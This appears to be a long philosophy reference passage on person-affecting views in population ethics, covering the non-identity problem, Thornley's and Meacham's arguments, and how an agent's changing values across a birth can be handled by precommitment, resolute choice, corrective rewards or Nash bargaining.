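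### Why hardly anyone is certain to exist

The clinic's embryo fixed Bea's identity before Ann made any decisions, but in ordinary conception, earlier decisions can change which child is conceived. Wiblin and Harris give the example of a customer who goes back to ask for a missing dollar of change and slightly delays everyone in the queue. Sooner or later the delay changes which child some couple conceives, and eventually the whole population is different.

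Almost no future person, then, will exist whichever option someone chooses. The necessary people are nearly the same as the people alive now, so the necessary-people view shares the faults of the present-people view, including its indifference to toxic waste. To find a clear difference between the two views, one participant in the discussion of Shah's post had to imagine the last creature on Earth deciding whether to wreck the planet before an alien, not yet born, arrives from far away. The alien will exist in any case, so it is a necessary person but not a present one.

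Wiblin asked Greaves whether the view might do better in a world where identities were less fragile. She thought it reasonable to debate whether a moral theory has to give plausible answers in every possible world, or only in worlds we could bring about. But she couldn't see why anyone should be reassured that a theory succeeds in a set of worlds that excludes the actual one.

The philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 how much trouble this causes for familiar moral judgements. In his example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child, who has a hard start and a life that is worth living, but not by much. Had she waited until she was 21, she could have given a child a much better life. But waiting would not have helped the child she had, because a different child would have been born instead. This undermines the natural complaint that her decision was bad for her child.

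Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The same-people Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the two outcomes contain different children. A function that counts only the mother ranks the outcomes equally, and so does the necessary-people view.

### Amy and Bobby

Several philosophers now accept that the girl may have either child. Elliott Thornley's *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* cites eight who have defended that kind of verdict. Fischer (2025), in *Couldn’t Be Happier*, raises a worry about the opposing intuition, that we have a moral reason to create a person with a great life instead of someone else with a merely good one. Thornley's argument is therefore designed to work whichever verdict a person-affecting theorist gives.

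In a choice called One-Shot Non-Identity, the agent must create either Amy, at welfare level 1, or Bobby, at welfare level 100. Narrow person-affecting views imply that the agent may create Amy, while wide views imply that the agent must create Bobby.

A utility function that is exactly neutral about creating people cannot be wide. If creating Amy and creating Bobby each tie with creating nobody, then they tie with each other. Krueger's proposal therefore leads to a narrow view, provided the function applies to all these outcomes.

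Expanded Non-Identity makes things harder for narrow views by adding an option in which both people exist.

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Total welfare | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | none | 1 | 9 |
| Bobby alone | none | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

The last column gives the amount by which people fall short of the best life open to them, which is what harm-minimising theories count.

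Suppose the agent may still create Amy alone. Then the agent may choose an option that is worse in three respects than creating both, which would make Amy better off, add only a good life, and leave the two of them equally well off. A defender might say that creating both harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley replies that this is a reason for creating Bobby alone, not for creating Amy alone, which gives Bobby no life at all.

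Suppose instead that the agent may create both. Bobby then loses 90 units so that Amy can have a mediocre life. This would certainly be wrong if the only alternative were creating Bobby alone, and Thornley doubts that adding an option to give Amy an even worse life could make it acceptable. Even total utilitarianism, which critics often accuse of sacrificing particular people to create more people, forbids it.

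That leaves the verdict that the agent must create Bobby alone. But narrow views permit creating Amy when the only alternative is creating Bobby. So adding the option of creating both makes it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is also wrong. Thornley compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waiter said there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

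Creating Bobby in Amy's place does nothing for Amy, even though the new option shows that she could have had a better life. It can't be required for Bobby's sake either, or it would have been required before that option was added.

Ann's function has only existing people on its list, so it gives all three options the same score. This permits choosing either Amy alone or the two mediocre lives, so the function implies two of the three implausible verdicts. Harm-minimising theories that identify people in the ordinary way select Bobby alone, and their choices follow the pie-shop pattern.

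### One decision or two

Wide views avoid that trilemma because they imply that creating Amy alone was already wrong, but they face a problem when the choices are separate. In Two-Shot Non-Identity, the agent first chooses whether to create Amy at 1 or nobody, then whether to create Bobby at 100 or nobody. Every person-affecting view, as Thornley defines the term, permits either option in each choice on its own. An agent can therefore create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, producing the outcome that wide views forbid in the one-shot case.

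A wide view could permit the sequence. Thornley tests this kind of view with two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's creation. If the levers move separately, the view permits the agent to pull one and then the other. If they are tied together, so that the agent must pull both or neither, the choice is again between Amy and Bobby, and pulling both is wrong on this view. It seems odd that tying the levers together should change whether the agent may pull both.

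A wide view could forbid the sequence instead, but then past choices matter in a strange way. Suppose a friend asks for moral advice about having a child. The view would require her to have the child if she already has one whose life is worse than the new child's would be. It would forbid her to have the child, however wonderful its life would be, if she once declined to have one who would have been happier.

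Intermediate versions make the verdict depend on whether the agent foresaw the second choice, or intended to decline it. Thornley offers a short proof that none of them gets away:

1. With the levers tied together, a wide view implies that pulling both is wrong.
2. If tying makes no moral difference, pulling both is wrong when they are separate. So an agent who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right.
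3. If past choices make no moral difference, an agent who has not pulled the left lever must not pull the right one either.
4. Pulling the right lever is declining to create Bobby. So the agent must always create Bobby, which no person-affecting view can accept.

A defender can reject the premise about tying. In a footnote, Thornley credits Olle Risberg with observing that tying the levers removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Perhaps creating Amy alone is acceptable only when those options exist. Thornley replies with a case in which the agent has four buttons, one for each combination. Risberg's suggestion would permit the agent to press the button for Amy alone even though the agent could press the button for Bobby alone instead, which goes against the point of a wide view.

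A better way to use the same observation is to adopt the rule that an agent must not choose a plan leading to Amy alone while a plan leading to Bobby alone is still open. This rule forbids pressing the Amy button, pulling the tied levers, and setting out to pull the separate levers in turn. But once the agent has pulled the left lever, Bobby alone is no longer possible, so declining to create him is no longer wrong. The past matters only because it determines which options remain. An agent who can't bind herself to a plan may still end up with Amy alone, and Thornley would ask why each step is acceptable when the two together are not. The reply has to be that taking each step and planning to take both are different choices with different alternatives. Anyone who thinks the available options determine who counts already accepts this.

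### Pairing people across outcomes

Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* is the most developed attempt at a wide view. It starts from the harm-minimising rule and counts non-existence as 0 when working out the best a person could have had.

Applied with ordinary identities, the rule would permit the 14-year-old to have her child now, since each child has the only life it could have had. Meacham changes which people the rule compares. He borrows the idea of a counterpart from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that "Bob could have been a plumber" is true if someone sufficiently like Bob, in another possible world, is a plumber. Which similarities matter depends on the context. Meacham wants moral judgements to be more stable than that, so he proposes fixed conditions for pairing the people in one outcome with those in another:

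- No one has more than one partner.
- People who already existed before the choice keep their own identities.
- The pairing matches as many people as possible. This is the "saturating" part.
- Among the pairings that remain, the theory uses one that gives the outcome under assessment the least harm.

In the girl's choice, her own welfare is 10 either way, and her child's is 5 if she has it now or 10 if she waits. She pairs with herself across the two outcomes, and the two possible children pair with each other because they are the only people left. Having a child now does 5 units of harm and waiting does none, so she should wait. The natural complaint that she could have given "her child" a better start is therefore true in the sense that matters to the theory.

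The fourth condition matters when populations differ in size. Suppose one outcome contains a single new person with welfare 10, and another contains two, with welfare 10 and 5. Pairing the person at 5 with the one at 10 would make the larger population look harmful. The condition instead pairs the two people at 10 and leaves the person at 5 unpaired, so that person's lower welfare doesn't count as a harm. Neither outcome does any harm, so both are permissible.

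The same procedure pairs Amy alone with Bobby at 100, so creating only her does 99 units of harm and creating only him does none. If creating both is a third option, it does 90. Creating only Bobby is right whether or not that option is available, so the theory avoids the pie-shop pattern here. In the two-shot case, however, creating Amy does no harm when the alternative is nobody, and declining to create Bobby afterwards does none either. The theory permits both steps, so its verdict depends on whether someone has tied the levers.

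Meacham also uses the pairing to avoid the repugnant conclusion, which is that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. In his small-scale example, the choice is between ten people at welfare level 100 and a much larger number at level 1. Ten people in the larger population are paired with the ten happy ones, and each is 99 units worse off than their counterpart. Choosing the larger population therefore causes 990 units of harm, however many more people it contains, while choosing the smaller one causes none.

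This may no longer be about what happens to particular people, since the child born now and the child born seven years later are paired only because they are the ones left over. Meacham allows that the result might be only "person-affecting-ish", but says it would still be interesting if it solved Parfit's problems.

Harm-minimising also counts against having children when there is more than one way to bring them up. Thornley gives the example of twins who could have welfare levels of 99 and 100, or of 100 and 99. Either way, one twin could have had a slightly better life, so the rule recommends having neither. Meacham's pairing avoids this if the twins don't yet exist, because it can match 99 with 99 and 100 with 100. But suppose Ann could divide her time so that two future children have welfare levels of 5 each, or of 6 and 4. On any pairing that matches both children, each division does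 1 unit of harm, because one child would have been better off under the other division. Having no children does no harm, so the rule requires Ann to remain childless.

Greaves told Wiblin and Harris that she found some of this work "quite promising", but she did not go as far as accepting Meacham's theory. Like any other consistent theory, it is subject to the impossibility theorems, so it has to give up something attractive, and she thought the repugnant conclusion was "not actually that bad" once you have seen the alternatives. She also said that reasonable people could disagree.

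### Defences that give up the ranking

Meacham's theory breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and some defenders see nothing wrong with that. A participant in the discussion of Shah's post described a person who would like a child but not the work of being a good parent. Suppose Ann could have no child and stay at 10, be a mediocre mother at (11, 3), or be a devoted one at (9, 8). If her only options were no child and (11, 3), she could have Bea. But with (9, 8) available, being a mediocre mother is wrong, and she isn't willing to be a devoted one, so she has no child.

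This is Morgenbesser's pattern. Ann switches from (11, 3) to no child because devoted motherhood is available, even though she doesn't choose it. Yet her reasoning sounds sensible. She thinks that she would owe Bea a better life if she had her, but that she doesn't owe it to anyone to have her. Thornley could still ask for whose sake Ann refrains, since Bea gains nothing from it. The defender can answer that Ann refrains for her own sake, to avoid a duty she would otherwise have to meet, and that no one is in a position to complain. This answer is easier to accept here than in Expanded Non-Identity, where the agent has no welfare at stake and must still switch from Amy to Bobby.

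Another commenter went further and treated population ethics as a set of principles by which new people can hold their creators accountable. Suppose a selfish millionaire brings a child into existence for $1,000 and then gives her no more than a poor family could. That seems bad, since he could easily have done better. It seems fine for a poor family to have a child in the same circumstances and care for her with everything it has. The children fare equally well, so the difference must lie in what the parents could have done.

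Shah offered an explanation that keeps the ranking, in which criticising the millionaire gives people like him an incentive to choose better. But Shah noted that this can't explain the judgement in a thought experiment where nobody ever observes the choice. Shah regards such principles as useful approximations to a calculation of consequences, and says the pump shouldn't much trouble someone who thinks the principles are the truth about morality.

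The commenter's larger claim was that there is no impartial standpoint from which to rank every possible population. On this account, ethics is about people's interests and goals, which give fairly definite guidance when a choice doesn't affect who will exist. When it does, the choice also changes how many interests there are and what they are, so there may be no fact about which population serves them best. A person can then devote most of her effort to existing people and observe some minimum standards towards those she creates, such as not giving a child a poor life when a much better one would require almost no sacrifice.

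An indifference method modifies a reward function, and on this defence morality doesn't supply one, so Krueger's proposal can't be applied. The defence also relies more on judgement than Meacham's formula does. "Almost nothing" has no exact value, so two people could apply the standard conscientiously and disagree about whether a parent should wait seven years.

The dispute was still going on at the end of 2025. *It's Good To Create Happy People* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a long blog post against person-affecting views, stressed that if creating happy people is good, preventing extinction becomes a key priority, because the future could contain 10⁵² people or more. In the exchange that followed, a defender replied that the most plausible person-affecting views have no single impartial ranking of outcomes, and that there are straightforward reasons why supposedly irrelevant alternatives matter.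 The opposing side found it crazy to give up the claim that a world would be better if everyone in it were a million times better off and many happy people joined them.

That objection is weaker against a rule about what to choose. Under the fixed list, the necessary-people view and harm-minimising, Ann should choose (1,000, 8) over (10, none), because she gains so much herself. A defender who gives up the ranking can follow any of these rules and only has to stop calling the chosen outcome better from everyone's point of view. Giving up the ranking helps less with the size of the future. If nobody's existence is settled and no ranking covers the possibilities, an agent has no reason to bring the 10⁵² people into existence. Critics who think the agent obviously does have a reason will not accept a theory built to avoid that conclusion.

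## The child born overnight: when tomorrow's self disagrees

Who counts depends on Ann's options under the necessary-people view, but on the date under the present-people view, because each birth adds someone. Krueger's respondent thought this was a more fundamental problem than the conflict with Pareto. An indifference method could give someone a utility function that expresses the person-affecting view as of today. But a copy of them one day later would draw up a different function, covering different people, and would object to what the first had arranged.

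Krueger asked for a concrete example, and the respondent described a guest room in which a new person will come into existence overnight. Tonight the host is indifferent to creating this person, whether happy or sad, and so is indifferent between certain arrangements of the atoms in the room. By morning, one of those arrangements would be a happy person and another a sad one, and the host would no longer be indifferent between them.

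The example needs a small change. The inference from "creating either person is neutral" to "it doesn't matter which" uses the same step as Broome's proof, so the argument works against a utility function but not against the critical-range view. If the sad person's life would fall below zero, the exception for miserable lives already gives the host a reason to care tonight. The difficulty is clearest when both possible lives are worth living and one is much better.

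### An injection tonight or an operation tomorrow

Suppose Bea will be born tonight whatever Ann does. Before the birth, Ann can have an injection that raises Bea's lifetime welfare from 3 to 8 and lowers her own from 11 to 10. If she skips it, an operation tomorrow will do Bea just as much good, but it will cost Ann 3 units instead of 1. (The story and its figures are this reference's own.)

| What Ann does | Outcome | Evening score (Ann only) | Morning score (Ann and Bea) |
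|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (11, 3) | 11 | 14 |
| Injection tonight | (10, 8) | 10 | 18 |
| Operation tomorrow | (8, 8) | 8 | 16 |

In the evening Ann counts only herself, so she picks (11, 3) over (10, 8) and skips the injection. In the morning she counts Bea as well, and gives up 3 to move from (11, 3) to (8, 8). Bea gets the same life the injection would have given her, but Ann loses 3 instead of 1. The result is worth 8 by Ann's evening values and 16 by her morning values, while the injection would have been worth 10 and 18.

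The loss depends on how large a burden the operation places on Ann. If the burden were more than 5 units, morning Ann would refuse the operation, because the burden would exceed Bea's gain. She would regret the evening's choice but could do nothing worthwhile about it. If the burden were less than 1 unit, waiting would be better for Ann than the injection, and both selves would be content. Only a burden between 1 and 5 units leaves Ann with an outcome that both selves rank below one she passed up.

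The necessary-people view avoids this particular loss, because it already counts Bea in the evening, and Ann has the injection.

### Two rankings and one circle

From best to worst, evening Ann ranks the outcomes (11, 3), (10, 8), (8, 8), and morning Ann ranks them (10, 8), (8, 8), (11, 3). Both rankings are complete and transitive, so each has a utility function, although the respondent called the problem intransitivity.

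A circle appears only when we combine the two selves' preferences. Evening Ann prefers (11, 3) to (10, 8), both selves prefer (10, 8) to (8, 8), and Morning Ann prefers (8, 8) to (11, 3). Neither self holds all three preferences. One could make a circle in the same way by combining comparisons from any two people who disagree, and it would not show that either had intransitive preferences.

Ann's change is accurately called a "preference reversal", because she ranks (11, 3) above (10, 8) at night and below it the next day without learning anything in between. She already knew at night that Bea was coming, how well Bea's life could go and what she herself would give up for the operation.

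An agent with intransitive preferences has to change at least one of them to have a utility function, but Ann could keep every preference she has at either time and still need a way to coordinate her earlier and later selves. Her case also differs from Shah's money pump, where the agent's attitudes never change.

The respondent mentioned another dissenter besides tomorrow's self, a copy of the agent "one world over". This is presumably the same person in a possible world where different people exist. Suppose Ann has a welfare level of 10 and could have either Bea, with a level of 3, or Carl, with a level of 8. Ann counts only the child she has, so she prefers whichever world she is in. If she has Bea, she scores her own world at 13 and Carl's at 10. If she has Carl, she scores her own world at 18 and Bea's at 10.

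These two Anns disagree without any passage of time, so their disagreement is not a reversal. But it complicates the advice to consult tomorrow's preferences tonight, because Ann's choice tonight determines which preferences she will have tomorrow.

### Seeing the morning coming

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, someone has a dynamic choice problem when each of their choices seems to suit their concerns but the series as a whole serves those concerns badly. Economists distinguish naive choice, which follows whatever plan looks best now and ignores the coming change in tastes, from sophisticated choice, which allows for it. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find conditions under which a person with changing tastes still behaves consistently, because both kinds of choice lead to the same plan and a single unchanging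 utility function can represent it.

With the values in the table, Ann does not meet them. If she is naive, she ends up at (8, 8). If she is sophisticated, she sees that skipping the injection will lead to the operation and leave her at 8. The injection leaves her at 10, so she chooses it.

Bea thus gets the better life even though evening Ann has no concern for her. Ann has the injection because she foresees her own generosity the next day and wants to protect herself from it. If the operation lowered Ann's welfare by 6 units, or didn't exist, she would expect no such generosity, and Bea would live at 3.

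Suppose the hospital will, for a fee of half a unit, permanently bar Ann from being the donor the operation needs. She can then skip the injection, knowing that morning Ann cannot donate, and end at (10.5, 3). In the evening she values this outcome at 10.5 and the injection at 10, so she pays the fee, and she would pay up to a full unit.

Morning Ann scores (10.5, 3) at 13.5, lower than any outcome in the table. The fee does not improve anyone's welfare. Both selves would prefer (11, 3), which Ann could get without paying the fee if she could trust herself not to change anything in the morning. So foresight prevents one loss that both selves can see, but when Ann can buy a lock, it leads to another, which falls mostly on Bea.

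The respondent had such cases in mind, and warned of actions that change one's own capabilities in ways one later regrets, and of bets that look lose/lose when they are settled. Suppose Ann has had the injection and someone offers her a coin toss. She gains 1 unit on heads and half a unit on tails, and either way Bea loses 5. In the evening Ann sees a gain whichever way the coin lands, but in the morning she sees a loss either way, because the possible totals are 14 and 13.5, and without the bet she would have had 18.

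### Strotz's quarrel with himself

Economists had studied agents like this long before anyone applied indifference methods to population ethics. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person who chooses the best plan for spending a fixed stock over time will keep to it when free to reconsider. He concluded that the person will generally abandon the plan even if everything turns out as expected, so that new information can't explain the change.

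The trouble comes from weighting pleasures by their distance from the present. For example, someone might give today's pleasures a weight of 1, tomorrow's 0.5 and the next day's 0.45. Tonight, 10 units of pleasure tomorrow are worth 5 to her and 12 units the day after are worth 5.4, so she plans to wait for the 12. The next day, the 10 units are worth 10 and the 12 are worth 6, so she takes the 10.

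Strotz proved that, in his model, plans hold in general only if the weights shrink by the same proportion with each step into the future. In this case, which he called harmony, plans hold because the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as time passes. With weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, for example, waiting scores higher both tonight, by 9.72 to 9, and tomorrow, by 10.8 to 10.

The same condition applies to Ann if we replace dates with people. Say that Bea's welfare has weight w in the evening and weight 1 in the morning. Evening Ann will then give up as much as 5w units to raise Bea from 3 to 8, and morning Ann will give up as much as 5. A weight just above 0.2 would be enough for evening Ann to have the injection, which requires giving up 1 unit. But for any w below 1, morning Ann would accept losses between 5w and 5 units that evening Ann would refuse.

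Harmony requires Bea to have the same weight before and after her birth. The weight could be 1 throughout, as it is for a classical utilitarian, or 0 throughout, so that Ann never counts her own daughter, or something in between. Any constant weight rules out the idea that Bea begins to count when she is born. Someone who discounts the future can become consistent by discounting at a constant rate, but the present-people view has no similar remedy, because its distinguishing feature is the change in weight at birth.

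Strotz described two strategies for a person who recognises the problem. One is precommitment, in which she removes options from her future self or attaches penalties to them. (Strotz had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.) The other is consistent planning, in which she chooses the best plan among those she will actually carry out. The bar on donating is a precommitment, and the injection is consistent planning. Strotz expected people who were certain about the future to prefer precommitment whenever it was available, as Ann does.

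He also compared the person to a family of brothers living off an estate. Each brother cares about all of them, but to different degrees, and the eldest divides the yearly income. Each year the eldest dies, and the next brother takes over with his own favourites. The eldest may therefore tie up the money in a trust, or give some brothers much more now because his successors will give them less. Ann's family is growing rather than shrinking, but the same temptation arises.

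According to Shefrin (2025), when economists speak of changing utility functions, they typically mean that people appear to change their minds over time. In one respect, neither Ann nor Strotz's consumer changes their mind. Ann follows the same rule on both days, counting whoever is alive now. Her ranking changes because by morning "now" refers to a different moment.

### Generations that take turns

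Among writers on population, Dasgupta came closest to the respondent's problem, though he put it in terms of generations. Dasgupta (1988) argued in *Lives and well-being* that we should not expect one overall ethical ordering when we can choose the size of future generations. In *Population, consumption and resources*, Dasgupta (1997) developed a "generation-relative ethics" and applied it to a model of overlapping generations. Disagreements like Ann's should arise in this setting, since people who were outsiders when their parents made a decision become members of the community that makes the next one.

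Critics had called the theory incoherent because it doesn't yield a two-place relation of the form "A is better than B". Dasgupta (2016), in *Birth and Death*, answered that this is a fault only if we have to evaluate states of affairs "from nowhere". In his theory, the comparison has a third place, for the state from which one evaluates the others, so (11, 3) can be better than (10, 8) as seen from the evening and worse as seen from the morning. According to INET Oxford's abstract for the lecture *Birth and Death*, bringing personhood into population ethics raises "the spectre of intransitivity", but Dasgupta held that the intransitivity is illusory because the population in question shifts.

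Dasgupta's answer applies exactly to Ann's circle, which disappears once each comparison specifies its standpoint. But the extra loss from the operation remains, because Ann can still end up with (8, 8), which is worse than (10, 8) from both standpoints. Relativity explains how both rankings can be acceptable, but not what Ann should do when she will hold each of them in turn.

Dasgupta turned to game theory to address this problem. In his model, which the economist Maskin discusses in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*, each generation should choose only the size of the next one and leave later sizes to later people. Population over time is then the equilibrium of a game between generations. Maskin agrees with this picture but recommends a different kind of equilibrium. Dasgupta's generations take later choices as given, but Maskin points out that later generations would probably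 respond if the present one chose differently.

Ann's outcome can depend on whether she treats tomorrow's operation as fixed. Suppose that having the operation after the injection would leave her another 3 units worse off and not help Bea any further. If Ann assumes she will have the operation whatever she does tonight, she expects to end up at 7 with the injection and 8 without it, so she skips it. In the morning, the operation is worth having. Each choice is best given the other, so Ann is stuck at (8, 8). If she instead recognises that she will have the operation only if she skips the injection, she has the injection and gets (10, 8).

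Peter Hammond came to population ethics from the study of changing preferences. His 1976 paper *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* is part of the literature on how a consumer can make plans that he will carry out. In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights* (1988), Hammond applied dynamically consistent norms to decision trees in which choices affect who exists. He found that such norms lead to classical utilitarianism, given a form of ethical liberalism, the irrelevance of distant ancestors and a weak continuity condition.

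That result depends on more than consistency over time, so it counts less heavily against the present-people view than it would if consistency alone implied it. If Ann never counted Bea, she would be just as consistent, but she would not be a utilitarian. A defender of the view can therefore accept consistency and question the other conditions. Hammond himself thought that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families, and that recognising those interests is the better way to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

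### Has Ann made a mistake?

Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with his later self, as long as he takes the conflict into account. But he was writing about tastes, which people expect to change over time. The respondent regarded population ethics as aesthetics, a matter of how a decision-maker evaluates possible worlds, and on that view Ann's reversal is mainly a wasteful nuisance. Someone who thinks the person-affecting view is true has more to explain, because Bea's five units mattered in the morning and the only relevant change overnight was her birth.

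One explanation is that Bea's birth gives Ann a new obligation, much as a promise does. If a woman promises to drive a friend to the airport on Saturday, she is no longer free to spend the day as she likes, but we wouldn't call her inconsistent.

Promises differ somewhat from the present-people view, however, because a foreseen obligation affects what someone should do before it arrives. If the woman is certain on Thursday that she will make the promise on Friday, she already has a reason not to sell her car. By the same reasoning, Bea's certain birth should give Ann a reason to have the injection this evening. If the change is a fitting response to a new person's claims, it is harder to justify ignoring those claims the night before.

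The defence works better for another kind of reversal. Parfit's 14-year-old could agree that she should wait and have a different child later, have her baby anyway, and some years later be wholeheartedly glad that this child exists. It would be odd to call her gladness a mistake. She also loses nothing by it, since she can no longer exchange her child for the one she would have had. Ann loses by her reversal because she can still buy something in the morning.

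A defender who accepts the point about promises can count Bea from the moment her birth becomes certain. This necessary-people view moves the reversal to a moment when Ann's situation really has changed. Until then, Ann could have avoided any obligation to Bea by not having her, just as the woman could have avoided the drive by not promising it. But the view can also give Ann a motive to delay that moment, as it did at the fertility clinic.

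## Freezing, compensating or bargaining with later selves

A defender of the present-people view could leave the list of counted people alone and try to manage the disagreement between Ann's two selves. Krueger's respondent mentioned that one self can modify the agent to keep a past self's utility function in force, or the selves can bargain. The indifference methods add a third option, compensating Ann for the change in her values.

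In the overnight case, Ann can do nothing and end at (11, 3), have the injection tonight and end at (10, 8), or have the operation tomorrow and end at (8, 8). Evening Ann scores these outcomes at 11, 10 and 8, and morning Ann scores them at 14, 18 and 16. (The calculations about Ann and Bea below are this reference's own.)

### Keeping tonight's function for good

Suppose a pill would make Ann keep her evening utility function permanently. She would skip the injection, not want the operation in the morning, and stay at (11, 3). Evening Ann likes this outcome best, so she takes the pill if it is free. Her preferences never reverse, and no later self accepts a loss to undo what an earlier self did.

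The respondent described this as giving up the person-affecting view, which is accurate. Under the present-people view, Ann counts whoever is alive when she chooses. Tonight that is only Ann, but after the birth it includes Bea. The pill would make Ann continue to count only herself, so she would give Bea, by then a living infant, no more weight than she did before Bea existed. Narveson was in favour of making people happy, which would then include Bea.

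The exception for miserable lives doesn't help much because it gives no weight to changes in Bea's welfare above zero, as in the vitamin case. For a government, the problem gets worse over time. Once everyone on its frozen list had died, all its decisions would be like the toxic waste case.

The choice of date is also arbitrary. If Ann took the pill tomorrow morning, she would always count Bea but never count Bea's younger brother. Each self would rather preserve her own function, and evening Ann's function prevails only because she comes earlier.

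In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses a similar attempt to bind a later self. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities once he retires, and the decision is irreversible. Fernando wants to accept, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should accept, because his values in retirement will be far from his present ones and so deserve less weight.

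Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the example. Fernanda would like to spend the 10 per cent on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. Pettigrew's reasoning implies that she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri suggests that Fernanda's later values are morally better, so it would be reasonable to give them more weight.

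Ann is in Fernanda's position, since the pill would protect a narrow concern from a wider one that is about to replace it. A defender of the present-people view can't easily call Ann's morning values better, because on that view, each day's list is the right one for that day. Anyone who does call them better has a reason to let them guide Ann this evening, which means counting Bea before she is born.

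### Keeping to a plan without a lock

The pill changes Ann's values, and the hospital's bar on donating, which she could buy for half a unit, removes one of her options. Resolute choice leaves her values and options unchanged. A resolute agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because she adopted it, even if her preferences by then favour something else. Edward McClennen, the philosopher best known for defending resolute choice, argued that it can leave all of an agent's successive selves better off than a policy in which each self merely predicts what the next will do.

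Whether it benefits both of Ann's selves depends on what else she could do. If the hospital doesn't sell the bar, foresight leads her to have the injection. A resolute plan to skip both treatments would raise the evening score from 10 to 11 but lower the morning score from 18 to 14, so morning Ann would have no reason of her own to follow it.

If the bar is for sale, a foresighted Ann buys it, although both selves would rather keep the fee and end at (11, 3). She can reach that outcome with a resolute plan to decline the operation, and Bea lives at 3 in either case. Morning Ann will still be tempted, since the operation would raise her score from 14 to 16, but she must decline it because otherwise her earlier self would have bought the bar.

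### Paying Ann to accept the change

Ann's values still change at the birth, but a one-off corrective reward makes up the difference between her old and new prospects. The table shows how evening Ann evaluates her choices when she expects this reward.

| Evening choice | Best achievable by evening values | Expected by morning values | Payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the injection | 11 | 16 | −5 | 11 |
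| Have the injection | 10 | 18 | −8 | 10 |
| Skip it and buy the bar | 10.5 | 13.5 | −3 | 10.5 |

Ann skips the injection. In the morning the payment is fixed at −5, so doing nothing would give her 14 − 5 = 9 and the operation would give her 16 − 5 = 11. She has the operation and ends at (8, 8), which both selves rank below the injection. A far-sighted Ann with no corrective reward would have had the injection, so in this case the reward leads to a worse outcome than having no reward.

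Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the method to have this effect. Like their concert robot, Ann doesn't prepare for the change. The payment credits her with the 11 units she would have had without the operation, even though she can predict that she will have it. Her loss compared with the injection is the operation's burden minus 1, which is 2 units here. With a more burdensome operation, the loss could approach 4 before morning Ann would refuse the operation.

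The payment removes Ann's resistance to the change. She won't buy the bar, because it would reduce her total from 11 to 10.5, and she won't pay for the pill, because freezing her values would also give her 11. Bea gets a good life, but Ann gives up more for it than she needed to.

Ann would take the coming operation into account if the payment were based on the welfare she will actually have, instead of the best she could achieve by her evening values. If she skipped the injection, the payment would then be 8 − 16 = −8 and her total would be 8. Her total with the injection would still be 10, so without the bar she would have the injection. But the bar would still give her 10.5, so she would go back to buying it. Neither formula leads her to have the injection when the bar is for sale, because she ignores the operation under the original formula and pays to prevent it under the revised one.

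### A bargain between evening and morning

The respondent also imagined a more reflective agent who bargains with all the selves she might plausibly become. She acts for their benefit and trusts them to keep their side of the agreement because they reason as she does.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to predict or choose such an agreement. Each party's gain is measured against having no deal, and the gains are multiplied together. The solution is the agreement with the largest product among those that leave nobody worse off than having no deal.

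Suppose that without a deal each of Ann's selves simply does what she likes best at the time. Evening Ann skips the injection and morning Ann has the operation, so the result is (8, 8). For the injection, the Nash product is

(10 − 8) × (18 − 16) = 4

Morning Ann would reject keeping (11, 3) because it would leave her 2 below her no-deal score, although evening Ann would gain 3. The two selves therefore settle on the injection. Nash's theory also allows agreements to draw lots, but that wouldn't change the result. If the selves gave (11, 3) a probability of p, evening Ann's gain would be 2 + p and morning Ann's would be 2 − 4p, and the product would fall as p rose.

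The method doesn't require a common scale for the two selves' scores. Doubling all of morning Ann's scores would double every product, so the same agreement would still have the highest product.

This bargain requires no trust, because morning Ann has nothing to do in return for the injection. Evening Ann could reach the same result by foresight alone. Bargaining matters more when the later self has to give something up, but the result then depends on what each self can threaten to do.

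If the hospital sells the bar, the outcome without a deal becomes (10.5, 3). The injection would now lower evening Ann's score by half a unit, so she won't agree to it. Both selves would gain half a unit from (11, 3), in which evening Ann doesn't buy the bar and morning Ann declines the operation, so the product of their gains is 0.25. Drawing lots, with a 3/16 chance of the injection and a 13/16 chance of (11, 3), is slightly better. It gives expected gains of 5/16 and 5/4, with a product of about 0.39.

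Bea had been certain of a life at 8, and now has less than one chance in five of getting it. Her chance fell because evening Ann can now restrict what morning Ann does, and only morning Ann bargains on Bea's behalf. Bea's welfare matters no less to either self than it did before.

This agreement requires trust. If the draw goes against the injection, morning Ann has to decline the operation, even though having it would raise her score by 2. The respondent answers that all the selves follow the same reasoning, so if it allowed morning Ann to break the agreement, evening Ann would have predicted this and bought the bar. This gives Ann a reason to be someone who keeps such agreements, but by morning the chance to buy the bar has passed, so morning Ann has to be resolute to keep her side.

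### Which selves get a seat

So far, Morning Ann has been safe to bargain with because Bea's birth is certain. If Ann is still deciding whether to have Bea, tomorrow's Ann will count Bea only if Bea is born, and otherwise will count only herself.

Take the original choice between no child, (10, 3) and (10, 8), and call the self who would count Bea the mother. Suppose the mother takes part in the bargaining. Compared with having no child, (10, 8) leaves evening Ann's score at 10 and raises the mother's from 10 to 18. One self gains and none loses, so any agreement that respects unanimous gains will favour having Bea. If only selves who will exist whatever Ann chooses can take part, the mother is excluded and evening Ann is still neutral about having Bea. But evening Ann is then also indifferent between (10, 3) and (10, 8), which violates Pareto again.

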